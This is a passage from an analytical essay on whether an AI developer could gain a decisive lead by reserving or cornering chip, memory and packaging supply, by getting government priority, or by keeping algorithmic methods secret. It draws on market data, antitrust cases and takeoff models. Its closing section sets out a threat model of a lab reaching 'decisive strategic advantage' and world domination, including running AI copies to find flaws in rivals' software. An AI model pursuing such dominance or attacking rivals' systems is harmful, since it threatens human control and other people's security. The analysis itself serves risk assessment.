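Chip design and data centers have enough suppliers that one contract is unlikely to cut off any AI developer. A lab that Nvidia turned away could rent Google's or Amazon's chips, as Anthropic does. Wafer fabrication has far fewer suppliers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for customers, but all of them depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. A contract for most of TSMC's advanced output would leave several of them severely short of chips at once. The other stage with few suppliers is memory, where three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

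TSMC has not let any customer dictate its output. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in May that Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of chips in 2026 or 2027 if TSMC expanded as much as Nvidia wanted. The same article put Nvidia's expected sales for the year at about $373 billion. A podcast remark is a poor measure of demand, but the gap suggests that TSMC's caution limits Nvidia's sales considerably.

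Since labs mostly rent finished chips, one that wanted to lock up supply would usually need the help of a chip designer.

### Reserving, exclusive dealing and cornering

A reservation gives a buyer the right to some of a supplier's future output, often in return for a prepayment, and leaves the rest available to other buyers. Exclusive dealing is a promise not to trade with the other party's competitors, as when a data center agrees to install only one company's chips. A company corners a market when it controls so much of the supply that everyone else has to buy from it at the price it sets.

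News reports often confuse reserving chip supply with cornering it. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* uses "corner" for what are mostly reservations.

A large reservation can still do harm. Suppose a substrate plant sells half its output to Nvidia and half to other chip designers. Nvidia pays to triple the plant's capacity and takes everything the new lines produce. The other designers get as many substrates as before, but their share of the plant's output falls from a half to a sixth. That would matter a lot in a race like Gan's, where rivals keep up largely because their supply keeps growing.

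### Nvidia's reservations of 2026

In October and November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with most of its suppliers of chip substrates, packaging and testing. The details below come from Nvidia (2026) and *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the October deals.

| Supplier | What Nvidia is paying for or reserving | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden (substrates) | Expansion of a Japanese plant to three times its size, with a prepayment in the billions | From early 2028 |
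| Unimicron (substrates) | Reserved capacity at a Taiwanese plant | From spring 2027, in full by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus (substrates) | A more than 3.5-fold expansion of capacity dedicated to Nvidia | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Amkor (packaging) | Expansion in Arizona and South Korea, nearly $3 billion in all | By the end of 2028 in South Korea |
| SPIL (packaging) | More capacity dedicated to Nvidia, with multibillion-dollar funding | By mid-2029 |
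| KYEC (testing) | A new American site, with a $1.1 billion prepayment | April 2027 |

Half of the Amkor money comes from a $1.5 billion agreement that Nvidia and Amkor signed in July. The agreement runs for several years, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026). Uko (2026) concludes in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain through 2028.

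The suppliers must deliver and Nvidia must pay, but the announcements don't mention any requirement that these firms refuse other customers. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for example, expects to allocate a significant share of its substrate capacity to Nvidia by 2028, which leaves the rest for others. The phrase "dedicated to Nvidia" refers to particular production lines, most of which don't exist yet.

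Memory accounts for more of the money. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of the company's filing. They rose to $119 billion by the spring of 2026 and $279 billion by July. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the increase to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement" (quoted in Peddie, *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports commitments of $390 billion by late October 2026.

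The $390 billion in commitments is large even for Nvidia. Its goods cost about $29 billion to produce in the latest quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate. If its costs kept doubling every year, as its revenue has, they would cover about 20 months. The commitments therefore look like those of a company that expects to keep growing fast, and they need not reflect any intention to hoard.

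The $530 billion total also includes promises to Nvidia's own customers. 卜, in *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元*, reports that the total rose from $184 billion in one quarter and covers six kinds of obligation, including guarantees of data-center leases and $36 billion of agreements that support smaller cloud companies. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a newer total of $540 billion. The two totals probably count different things, since they differ by only $10 billion while supply commitments alone grew by $111 billion between them.

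Nvidia's reservations mainly threaten other chip designers and affect AI labs indirectly. If Google could not get enough packaging or memory for its TPUs, Anthropic would get fewer chips, while a lab that relies on Nvidia would be unaffected. Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's buying already "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity" at TSMC and elsewhere. That looks doubtful for 2026, because Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. But those chips used capacity that Google and Broadcom had arranged earlier. The capacity Nvidia reserved this autumn will mostly become available in 2027 and 2028, so the claim may be more accurate for those years.

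### The Ohio campus

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the cost of a data-center site in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. In return for the guarantee, the site will host only Nvidia's chips, with what Kress called limited exceptions. The first stage is 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support another 3.75 (Nvidia 2026).

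The guarantee covers specified parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments, plus some of the site's remaining value, up to $105 billion. It takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030 and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Fortune (2026) reports that some critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia is supporting a customer that will spend the money on Nvidia's products. Nvidia denies this, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease.

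The exclusivity applies only to this campus, so OpenAI can use other companies' chips elsewhere. AMD and Broadcom can't sell chips for this site, but other labs can still buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that the contract allows another tenant to take over the capacity if OpenAI leaves, so the site is tied more firmly to Nvidia than to OpenAI.

The campus matters more for OpenAI's own share. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 gave it 11 to 15 percent of the world's compute, which implies a world total of very roughly 13 to 17 gigawatts. If that total tripled by the time the first stage was fully running, the stage's 4.25 gigawatts would be 8 to 11 percent of it, and the full 8 gigawatts would be 15 to 21 percent. A chip supplier's backing could thus give a large share to a lab whose own credit is too weak for such a lease. But the first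 buildings open in 2028, too late to help a lab that automates its research in 2027.

### OpenAI's memory agreements

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, its most direct attempt to secure supply at a bottleneck in the supply chain. The two companies planned to work toward making 900,000 wafers of memory a month for OpenAI's Stargate data-center program. Press estimates at the time put this at about 40 percent of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory.

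The percentage compares a target for later years with production in 2025, when world output was about 2.25 million wafers a month. If the two makers had met the whole target from new factories, total output would have risen to 3.15 million and OpenAI's share would have been 29 percent, without reducing anyone else's supply. If they had met it from existing factories, every other buyer, including makers of phones and laptops, would have lost 40 percent of its supply.

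Letters of intent generally don't oblige either side to trade, and OpenAI's have no publicly disclosed duration or exclusivity. It is unclear how much memory OpenAI has bought under them. They didn't stop the two makers from serving companies that supply OpenAI's competitors, such as Nvidia. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia committed to buy well over $100 billion of supplies, mostly memory, and it is developing its next generation of memory with SK Hynix.

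Memory did become scarce. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, says memory prices rose sixfold in a year. GMT8 Press, a less established source, reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron initially planned to supply only about 60 percent of the low-power memory Nvidia wanted for 2027. If that is right, even the biggest buyer couldn't secure all the memory it wanted, so no buyer has cornered the market.

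### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) sets out a theory of when companies gain by hurting competitors through their suppliers. A company can profit from making an input more expensive for everyone, itself included, if the price of its own product rises by more than its average cost.

Suppose a lab sells a million units of AI service at $10 each. Each unit costs the lab $6 and its rivals $10, which sets the market price, so the lab makes a profit of $4 million. It then spends $1 million reserving memory it doesn't need, which raises its rivals' cost, and so the price, to $12. Even if the lab's sales fall to 900,000 units, it earns $10.8 million and spends $6.4 million, including the reservation, for a profit of $4.4 million.

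How much harm the reservation does depends on whether suppliers can expand. If the lab withdraws a fraction w of total supply from the market, the price rises by roughly

w / (e + d),

where e is the elasticity of supply and d is the elasticity of the other buyers' demand. They then lose a fraction d · w / (e + d) of what they used to buy. Take a w of 20 percent and a d of 0.5. If supply is fixed, the price rises 40 percent and the other buyers lose a fifth of their supply. If e is 2, the price rises 8 percent and they lose only 4 percent, because new production makes up most of the difference.

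A lab might accept a financial loss to keep chips from its rivals, but in Gan's takeoff model this slows them only slightly. A rival that loses a fifth of its research compute finishes in 19.3 months instead of 18. If the leader already had 10 percent of the world's compute and ran the extra 20 percent itself, it would finish in 12.5 months. Hoarding chips to keep them from rivals is therefore a poor use of them in this model. The more serious danger is a leader that reserves a large share of supply and uses all of it.

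### The silver corner of 1980

The best-known modern attempt to corner a commodity was in silver. In 1979 the Texan brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt and their partners bought enormous quantities of silver and contracts for its future delivery, largely with borrowed money. The price rose from about $6 an ounce early that year to almost $50 in January 1980.

Then supply the Hunts could not control reached the market, as people melted down coins and tableware to sell the metal. The exchanges also limited how many contracts a trader could hold, and on January 21 the main New York exchange stopped taking orders except to close existing positions. By late March the price had collapsed to below $11, the Hunts could not meet their lenders' demands for cash, and banks had to arrange a loan of more than $1 billion to contain the damage.

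A corner in chips would differ from the Hunts' corner in silver in two ways that favor the buyer. Supply would be slower to rise, because households have no old AI chips to sell, as they had old silver to melt down, and a new factory takes years to build. A lab could also benefit from its chips by using them, whereas the Hunts could profit only by selling their silver, which would itself have pushed the price down. Unlike silver, though, a stockpile of chips loses value every year as better ones come out.

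The Hunts were ruined because they had promised to pay for more than they could afford if the price fell, and that weakness would remain. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025, when new American export rules left it with chips made for China and orders for parts that it could no longer use. Its commitments are now almost eight times as large as they were in autumn 2025. SemiAnalysis thinks they could pass $1 trillion but, according to 卜, asks whether Nvidia could meet them all in a downturn.

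### What stands in the way of a lockup

Suppliers have good reason to keep several customers. A memory maker that sold to only one lab would have to accept that lab's price when the contract ended, and would be left with idle factories if the lab failed. Nvidia has the same reasons to keep several buyers. Its founder, Jensen Huang, has long paid close attention to how its chips are allocated among cloud companies, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. When chips are scarce, allocation can matter as much as price, because the supplier decides who is served first.

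So far Nvidia has used that power to sell its chips to many customers. Its newest system went to five cloud companies in the first quarter of volume shipments. Sales to smaller clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion, compared with $60.1 billion for the largest cloud companies. Even Amazon, which has its own AI chips, plans to install 2 million more of Nvidia's in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia could start to favor one lab, but it would give up customers it has spent heavily to develop.

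Other chip designers are also reserving supply. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD has invested in substrates, packaging and testing. Liu (2026) finds in *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* that customers now choose chip designers partly for their ability to secure capacity. Competing reservations make it harder for any one company to lock up all the supply, but they also leave less for newcomers, who can't prepay billions.

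High prices also bring in new capacity, but slowly. Most of the expansions Nvidia is paying for will take between one and three years. Supply is therefore nearly fixed over a six-month lead, and the harsher case in the calculation above applies. If the race lasts several years, a lockup would have to cover each new factory as well as the existing ones.

Competition law is the last obstacle, but a limited one. American courts judge exclusive contracts mainly by how much of the market they close to competitors. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year exclusive contract for coal because it affected less than 1 percent of the relevant market. By that standard, an exclusive contract for a single campus in Ohio is unlikely to be illegal, but one for 40 percent of the world's memory might be.

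Buying many chips without demanding exclusivity is legally safer still. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a small sawmill complained that a much larger one, which bought about 65 percent of the region's alder logs, had bid up log prices to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court threw out the small mill's award, holding that it had to show that the high bids led its competitor to sell at a loss and that the competitor was likely to recover the loss later. A profitable lab that outbids everyone for chips would probably not be liable under that test. Cases also take years, so a ruling against a lockup could come long after a race of a few months had ended.

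### Governments

A government can set shares of compute by law. The clearest example is a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Under one of its licensing schemes, an American cloud company would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside a group of close allies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, days before companies would have had to comply.

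The United States still controls chip exports to China, but it loosened the rules in January 2026. The Commerce Department began to review exports of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, remained under the stricter policy.

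Very few chips have shipped under these terms. Nvidia's sales of H200-generation chips to China were less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and Nvidia assumed no revenue from AI chips there in its November forecast. Chinese authorities have also discouraged local companies from buying American chips, so the American rule only partly explains the low sales.

Export controls raise the compute share of all developers outside China, but only slightly for each one. Suppose China would have 20 percent of the world's compute without controls and has 10 percent with them, and everyone else divides the difference in proportion to their shares. An American lab with 12 percent would rise to 13.5 percent. Its compute relative to other American labs would not change, but its compute relative to a Chinese developer could more than double, though Chinese companies can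 still rent chips abroad.

A priority order could do far more for a single developer. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to keep renewing, lets the president require American companies to fill national defense orders before any others. In 2020 the government used it to speed up Covid-19 vaccine production. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, then had to cancel production slots for Tepezza, a drug for a serious eye disease, and patients faced a months-long shortage.

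The US government could treat chips the same way. It could order Nvidia to serve one national project first, or direct cloud companies to hand over chips already running, which would avoid the wait for new factories. It has much less power over TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The government could also use the same powers against a leading developer, by giving priority to its rivals or refusing licenses for its foreign data centers, and no private contract could protect the developer's share of chips from that.

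## Comparisons between developers: can secret methods stand in for chips?

A lab that can't get more chips, because rivals outbid it or a government sends them elsewhere, can still try to get more out of the ones it has by using better algorithms. But those algorithms also help rivals once they spread. To pull ahead with an ordinary share of the world's compute, a lab would need methods its rivals lack and would have to keep them secret long enough to use them.

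### The effective share

Suppose a lab has a share s of the world's compute and its methods are m times as efficient as everyone else's. It then acts as if it had m times its chips, so its share of all effective compute is

ms / (ms + 1 − s).

For a lab with 12 percent of the world's compute and a tenfold advantage, this comes to 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.88), or 58 percent. Any advantage above 7.3-fold would let the lab outweigh the rest of the world combined. It would need a much smaller advantage to outweigh only the other leading labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and the other four leading American labs had about 4.4 million, so OpenAI would have needed an advantage of just over 2.5-fold to outweigh those four.

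The formula treats m as a single number, but a method may help with some uses of chips and not others. The imaginary developer with 2 million chips used 900,000 for experiments and training and 1.1 million to run finished models. If its secret methods made only experiments and training ten times as efficient, its 2 million chips would count as 10.1 million, so m would be about 5. With 12 percent of the world's compute, its effective share would be 41 percent.

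Leaks shrink the advantage quickly. In Gan's model, a follower closes 10.6 percent of its remaining gap with the leader each month. In the table, the logarithm of m shrinks at that rate, and the leader is assumed to discover nothing new.

| Months after the discovery | Leader's remaining advantage | Effective share with 12% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 58% |
| 3 | 5.2 times | 41% |
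| 6 | 3.2 times | 31% |
| 12 | 1.8 times | 20% |
| 24 | 1.2 times | 14% |

The lab has more effective compute than everyone else combined for less than six weeks. A sudden leak to one large rival would be worse for the lab. If a rival with 15 percent of the world's compute learned all the lab's methods at once, the rival would have 44 percent of effective compute and the lab would have 35 percent.

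### How fast algorithms improve

How large m can become depends partly on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Model design, with data and model size held fixed | 1.6 times | not given |
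| Public designs and data, tested in small models | 1.9 times | not given |
| Pretraining of language models | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Cost of running open models, without hardware gains | 3 times | 1.5–7 |
| Scores on a combined capability index | 6 times | 2–50 |
| All training, including later stages | 10 times | 2–50 |
| Newer models catching up with older ones | 16–60 times | 2–200 |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain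 is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and an estimate that holds data fixed would leave out most of it. But Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also argue that the main value of design work was to make larger training runs possible, which their test doesn't measure.

Estimates based on pretraining leave out gains from later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open reasoning models whose base models were equally good at predicting text. Newer models in this comparison were still more capable, and they improved about half as fast as the best open models overall.

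The highest figures have a different problem because they track models that catch up with earlier ones, often through distillation, which means training on a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A leader has no better model to learn from, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how fast it could pull ahead.

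The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become more than 200 million times as compute-efficient in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this absurd result as a warning. Some statistical models also assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, which rules out secret advantages. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could make one of its own estimates several times too high or too low.

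Falling prices also overstate algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes only about threefold a year to algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

A three- to tenfold gain per year seems a reasonable range for the progress that outsiders can observe. The rate inside a leading lab could differ, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the biggest unknowns. Some of the measured gain depends on ever-larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this matters little if labs measure their progress every few months.

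### How many years of progress every chip is worth

A lab with 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute could multiply its compute by at most 7 to 10, even if it took over every other chip. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the logarithm of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the equivalent number of years of algorithmic progress. The last column below covers a lab that automates its research and improves its algorithms three times as fast as its rivals, roughly the speedup needed to double the overall pace of progress.

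| Yearly gain in efficiency | Progress equivalent to taking every chip | Time for the faster lab to gain a tenfold advantage, without leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 48–59 months | 29 months |
| 3 times | 21–25 months | 13 months |
| 6 times | 13–15 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 10–12 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 6–7 months | 3 months |

So one or two years of algorithmic progress is worth about as much as buying every AI chip in the world. But most of that progress also reaches rivals, and only the part they lack counts toward m. A lab whose methods are six months ahead has an m of 1.7 if efficiency triples each year and 3.2 if it rises tenfold each year. If the lab had 12 percent of the world's compute, its effective share would be 19 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second.

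Automated research could produce a larger advantage, but leaks would limit it. The gap stops growing when the leader's extra progress each month equals what its rivals learn from it. Suppose methods leak at Gan's rate and a lab improves its algorithms at three times the normal speed. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, the lab never gets more than about five times as efficient as its rivals. If they normally become ten times as efficient, its advantage reaches tenfold after about 10 months and levels off at about 30-fold. A lab with 12 percent of the chips would then have an effective share of 41 percent in the first case and 81 percent in the second. Whether secret methods could replace a dominant share of chips therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve inside labs and how fast those improvements leak out, and both rates are poorly known.

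### What 809 models show about past advantages

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers' private methods have mattered so far. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression is

ln(y / (1−y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(c) + period + developer + model.

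Here y is the score after a correction for guessing and c is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a firm's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever remains. Since a tenfold rise in compute adds 0.79, any other effect can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute:

M = 10^(effect / 0.79).

| Source of difference | Equivalent multiple of compute |
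|---|---|
| Growth in the top model's training compute | about 5,000 |
| Progress shared by all developers, from the first period to the last | 7.5 |
| Gap between the most and least efficient developers | up to 61 |
| Gap between a developer's own models (90th against 10th percentile) | 41 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models to training compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. The performance measure in their equation rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 was relative to other Meta models. By this calculation, extra compute can account for the entire gain.

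Private methods mattered more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and developers' own methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

### Whether leadership has to depend on compute

The regression doesn't fully support that conclusion. Compute explains most of the improvement *over time* because the top model's compute grew 5,000-fold, but compute differs much less between rival labs at any one time. On the regression's scale, a lab with twice its rival's training compute gains 0.24, and a lab with methods ten times as efficient gains 0.79. Secret methods could therefore determine which of two similarly sized labs leads, even in a period when most progress came from chips.

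The estimates are too imprecise to show whether any leading lab had such an advantage. The coefficients imply that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers, Anthropic about 9 times and Google about 6 times. But one standard error on OpenAI's figure is a factor of 7.5 in either direction, so the data are consistent with OpenAI having a large advantage over Google or none.

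A separate regression covers the 61 largest models from the main developers. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI was about four times as efficient as Google and about 30 times as efficient as Meta, which would be a large private advantage near the frontier. These figures are also shaky, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute and Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates. Leaving out the models with estimated compute didn't change their main result, but it also removed many of the models that matter most for comparing the leading developers.

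Part of the 61-fold gap may come from compute that wasn't counted. Microsoft's estimated advantage over small developers was about that large, and its Phi models relied heavily on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. As with DistilBERT, the usual way of counting leaves out the compute behind the larger models that write such text.

Some of the 41-fold spread within a single firm must come from data errors and from models being tuned for particular tasks (on a mathematics test the spread was 186-fold). The rest suggests that developers often didn't know in advance which recipes would work best. If so, a lab would struggle to maintain a tenfold advantage from one model to the next, but automated researchers would have a lot of room to find out why its best models were so efficient and apply the lessons to the others.

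The data also end in March 2025, before AI did a substantial part of the research, and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Mertens and colleagues added 10 of these, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Because the regression gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, it would misattribute an advantage that grew quickly to individual models. The regression is good evidence that nobody reached the frontier with little compute when people did the research, but it can't show whether a lab with automated researchers could.

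### DeepSeek and the lab with the most chips

Even a lab with much better methods might lose to a rival with more chips. A small lab that makes a breakthrough needs a year or two to build the data centers it needs to use it fully. A larger lab that learns of the idea can use it at once on chips it already has. Many methods also help more in larger training runs. If this is right, the lab with the most chips ends up ahead no matter which lab makes the breakthrough.

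The usual test case is DeepSeek. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 that came close to o1 on some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10^25, ten times as many.

This doesn't show that DeepSeek had a tenfold secret advantage. DeepSeek already knew that a reasoning model was possible, and it may have trained on the output of American models. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, which covers only models without reasoning, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, well below the central estimate for OpenAI. DeepSeek also made R1 freely available and published many of its methods, so larger labs could use its discoveries.

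DeepSeek has not taken the lead since then. On Epoch AI's capability index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. DeepSeek has instead done well with cheaper models. In July 2026 it had one of the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and all five were Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) credits open publication with helping Chinese labs stay close to the frontier despite their limited compute. DeepSeek's history therefore fits the argument that chips decide who leads, but it is a weak test of whether secret methods can stand in for chips, because DeepSeek published its methods.

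Epoch AI considers whether a lab could make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. Inventing better methods probably favors the larger labs, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying helps both sides, and if they gain equally, the compute gap stays tenfold. Distillation mainly helps the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The smaller the follower's model, the more performance it loses. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

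### What rivals would have to learn

The lab with the most chips can scale up a discovery only if it learns what the discovery is. Rivals could study o1's answers, and they knew from its release that the approach worked. An announcement alone can help rivals a lot. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though public information about it was limited.

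A lab with automated researchers could give away much less. If it kept its best models for internal use, rivals would have no output to train on and might not know there was anything to copy. Fewer employees might understand the newest methods, so rivals would learn less by hiring them. Labs don't always choose secrecy, though. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's pretraining losses gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Competitors can learn from loss figures that a lab has improved, but not which methods it used.

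The lab would give up revenue by withholding its models to protect its methods, and spies could still steal the methods. Rivals with their own automated researchers might also find the same ideas independently a few months later. Gan's leak rate comes from a period when leading models were on sale, so it could be too high or too low for a lab that withholds its models.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI suggests that a follower needs about three months for a new training run after it learns a method. Suppose a rival learns every method on the day the leader adopts it, but needs three months to put it to use. If the leader improves its algorithms at three times the normal pace, they will be 2.3 times as efficient as the rival's when the normal gain is threefold a year, and 5.6 times as efficient when it is tenfold. In either case, a rival with six times the leader's chips would have more effective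 compute than the leader, and a rival with twice as many would have less.

The argument about scaling up a rival's discovery also doesn't apply when the leader already has the most chips. If that lab makes the discovery, its rivals can at best copy it and end up as far behind as they were before.

### Why an efficient lab may want more chips

So far m has served as a substitute for chips, but it can also bring a lab more of them. If better methods make each chip m times as productive, the cost of a given amount of AI work falls by a factor of m. Suppose that a 1 percent fall in price raises demand by ε percent, and that the lab passes on its savings. The number of chips it needs then changes by a factor of

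m^(ε−1).

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the lab needs a third as many chips if ε is 0.5, the same number if ε is 1, and about three times as many if ε is 1.5. Economists call the added demand a rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described an early example in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased coal use.

After the release of R1, many investors feared that efficient training would reduce demand for chips, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in one day in January 2025. But over that year, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled and the world's total tripled. More recently, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while total compute had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Anthropic's spending on compute still grew about fourfold a year, from $433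 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

These figures are consistent with a strong rebound but don't isolate one, because models also attracted customers by becoming more capable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that compute prices may have been rising because algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. If ε were well below 1, the same improvement would have pushed prices down.

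The rebound could be very large for a leader with secret methods. In the earlier bidding example, revenue grew with the square root of output, which corresponds to an ε of 2. A lab with 12 percent of the world's chips and a tenfold advantage from its methods would then bid until it had 58 percent of the chips and 93 percent of effective compute. This assumes that every chip comes up for rent at once and that the methods stay secret. In practice, long contracts tie up many chips for years, and the methods might leak within months. Once they leaked, every lab would want more chips, and the leader would lose its reason to outbid the others. A leader that expected this would try to sign long contracts while its advantage lasted, since it could keep the chips after its rivals had learned the methods.

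## Arguments and scenarios: does a decisive advantage need most of the world's compute?

A lab with more effective compute than the rest of the world combined would be very hard to resist, but a lab might be able to dominate with much less. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage: technological or other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". A lab could have such an advantage without choosing to use it.

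Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner has to be safe from later attacks. A lab that could cripple a rival country but not survive the retaliation would not have a decisive advantage.

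### What a leader would need compute for

A leader might need compute to develop a decisive capability before anyone else, to run enough copies of its model to use that capability, and to stop others from catching up. The amounts needed can differ enormously. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. A lab could therefore be short of chips until it finished training and have plenty afterwards.

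The number of AI copies the leader needs depends on its plan. Finding a flaw in a rival's software might take a few thousand copies for a week, whereas running a large part of the world's economy would take a huge number for years. If the leader can finish before rivals catch up, holding them back might take no extra compute, but if the plan takes years, the rivals' chips matter throughout.

### The case for a large share

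Rivals whose models are a few months behind could still run many more copies than the leader. They could use those models to search their own software for flaws, watch for intrusions and study whatever the leader releases. The leader's models may also be less useful outside the lab than inside it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI training, from broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and warn that the narrow ones could advance rapidly without the broad ones. A lab could then be years ahead in AI research without being years ahead in weapons or politics.

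Much of a company's or country's power also comes from the amount of work it gets done. Designing products, managing suppliers and negotiating with governments all take many hours of thought, and a lab with a small share of the world's chips can supply only a limited number of those hours.

Physical production takes longer still. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output can't rise much above its current trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output, but too few for a robot army within a six-month lead. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* predicts that factories will lag behind software because robot technology improves more slowly than AI algorithms, and robots take longer to make more robots than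 AI takes to make better AI.

In the meantime, AI could make human workers more productive. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this, together with better-run organizations and a larger manual workforce, could raise physical output about tenfold. But most of the workers and factories would belong to other people, so the leader would have to trade with them or take control of them. The case for needing a large share of the world's compute is therefore strongest if the leader has to win by producing more than everyone else.

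### Better models against more models

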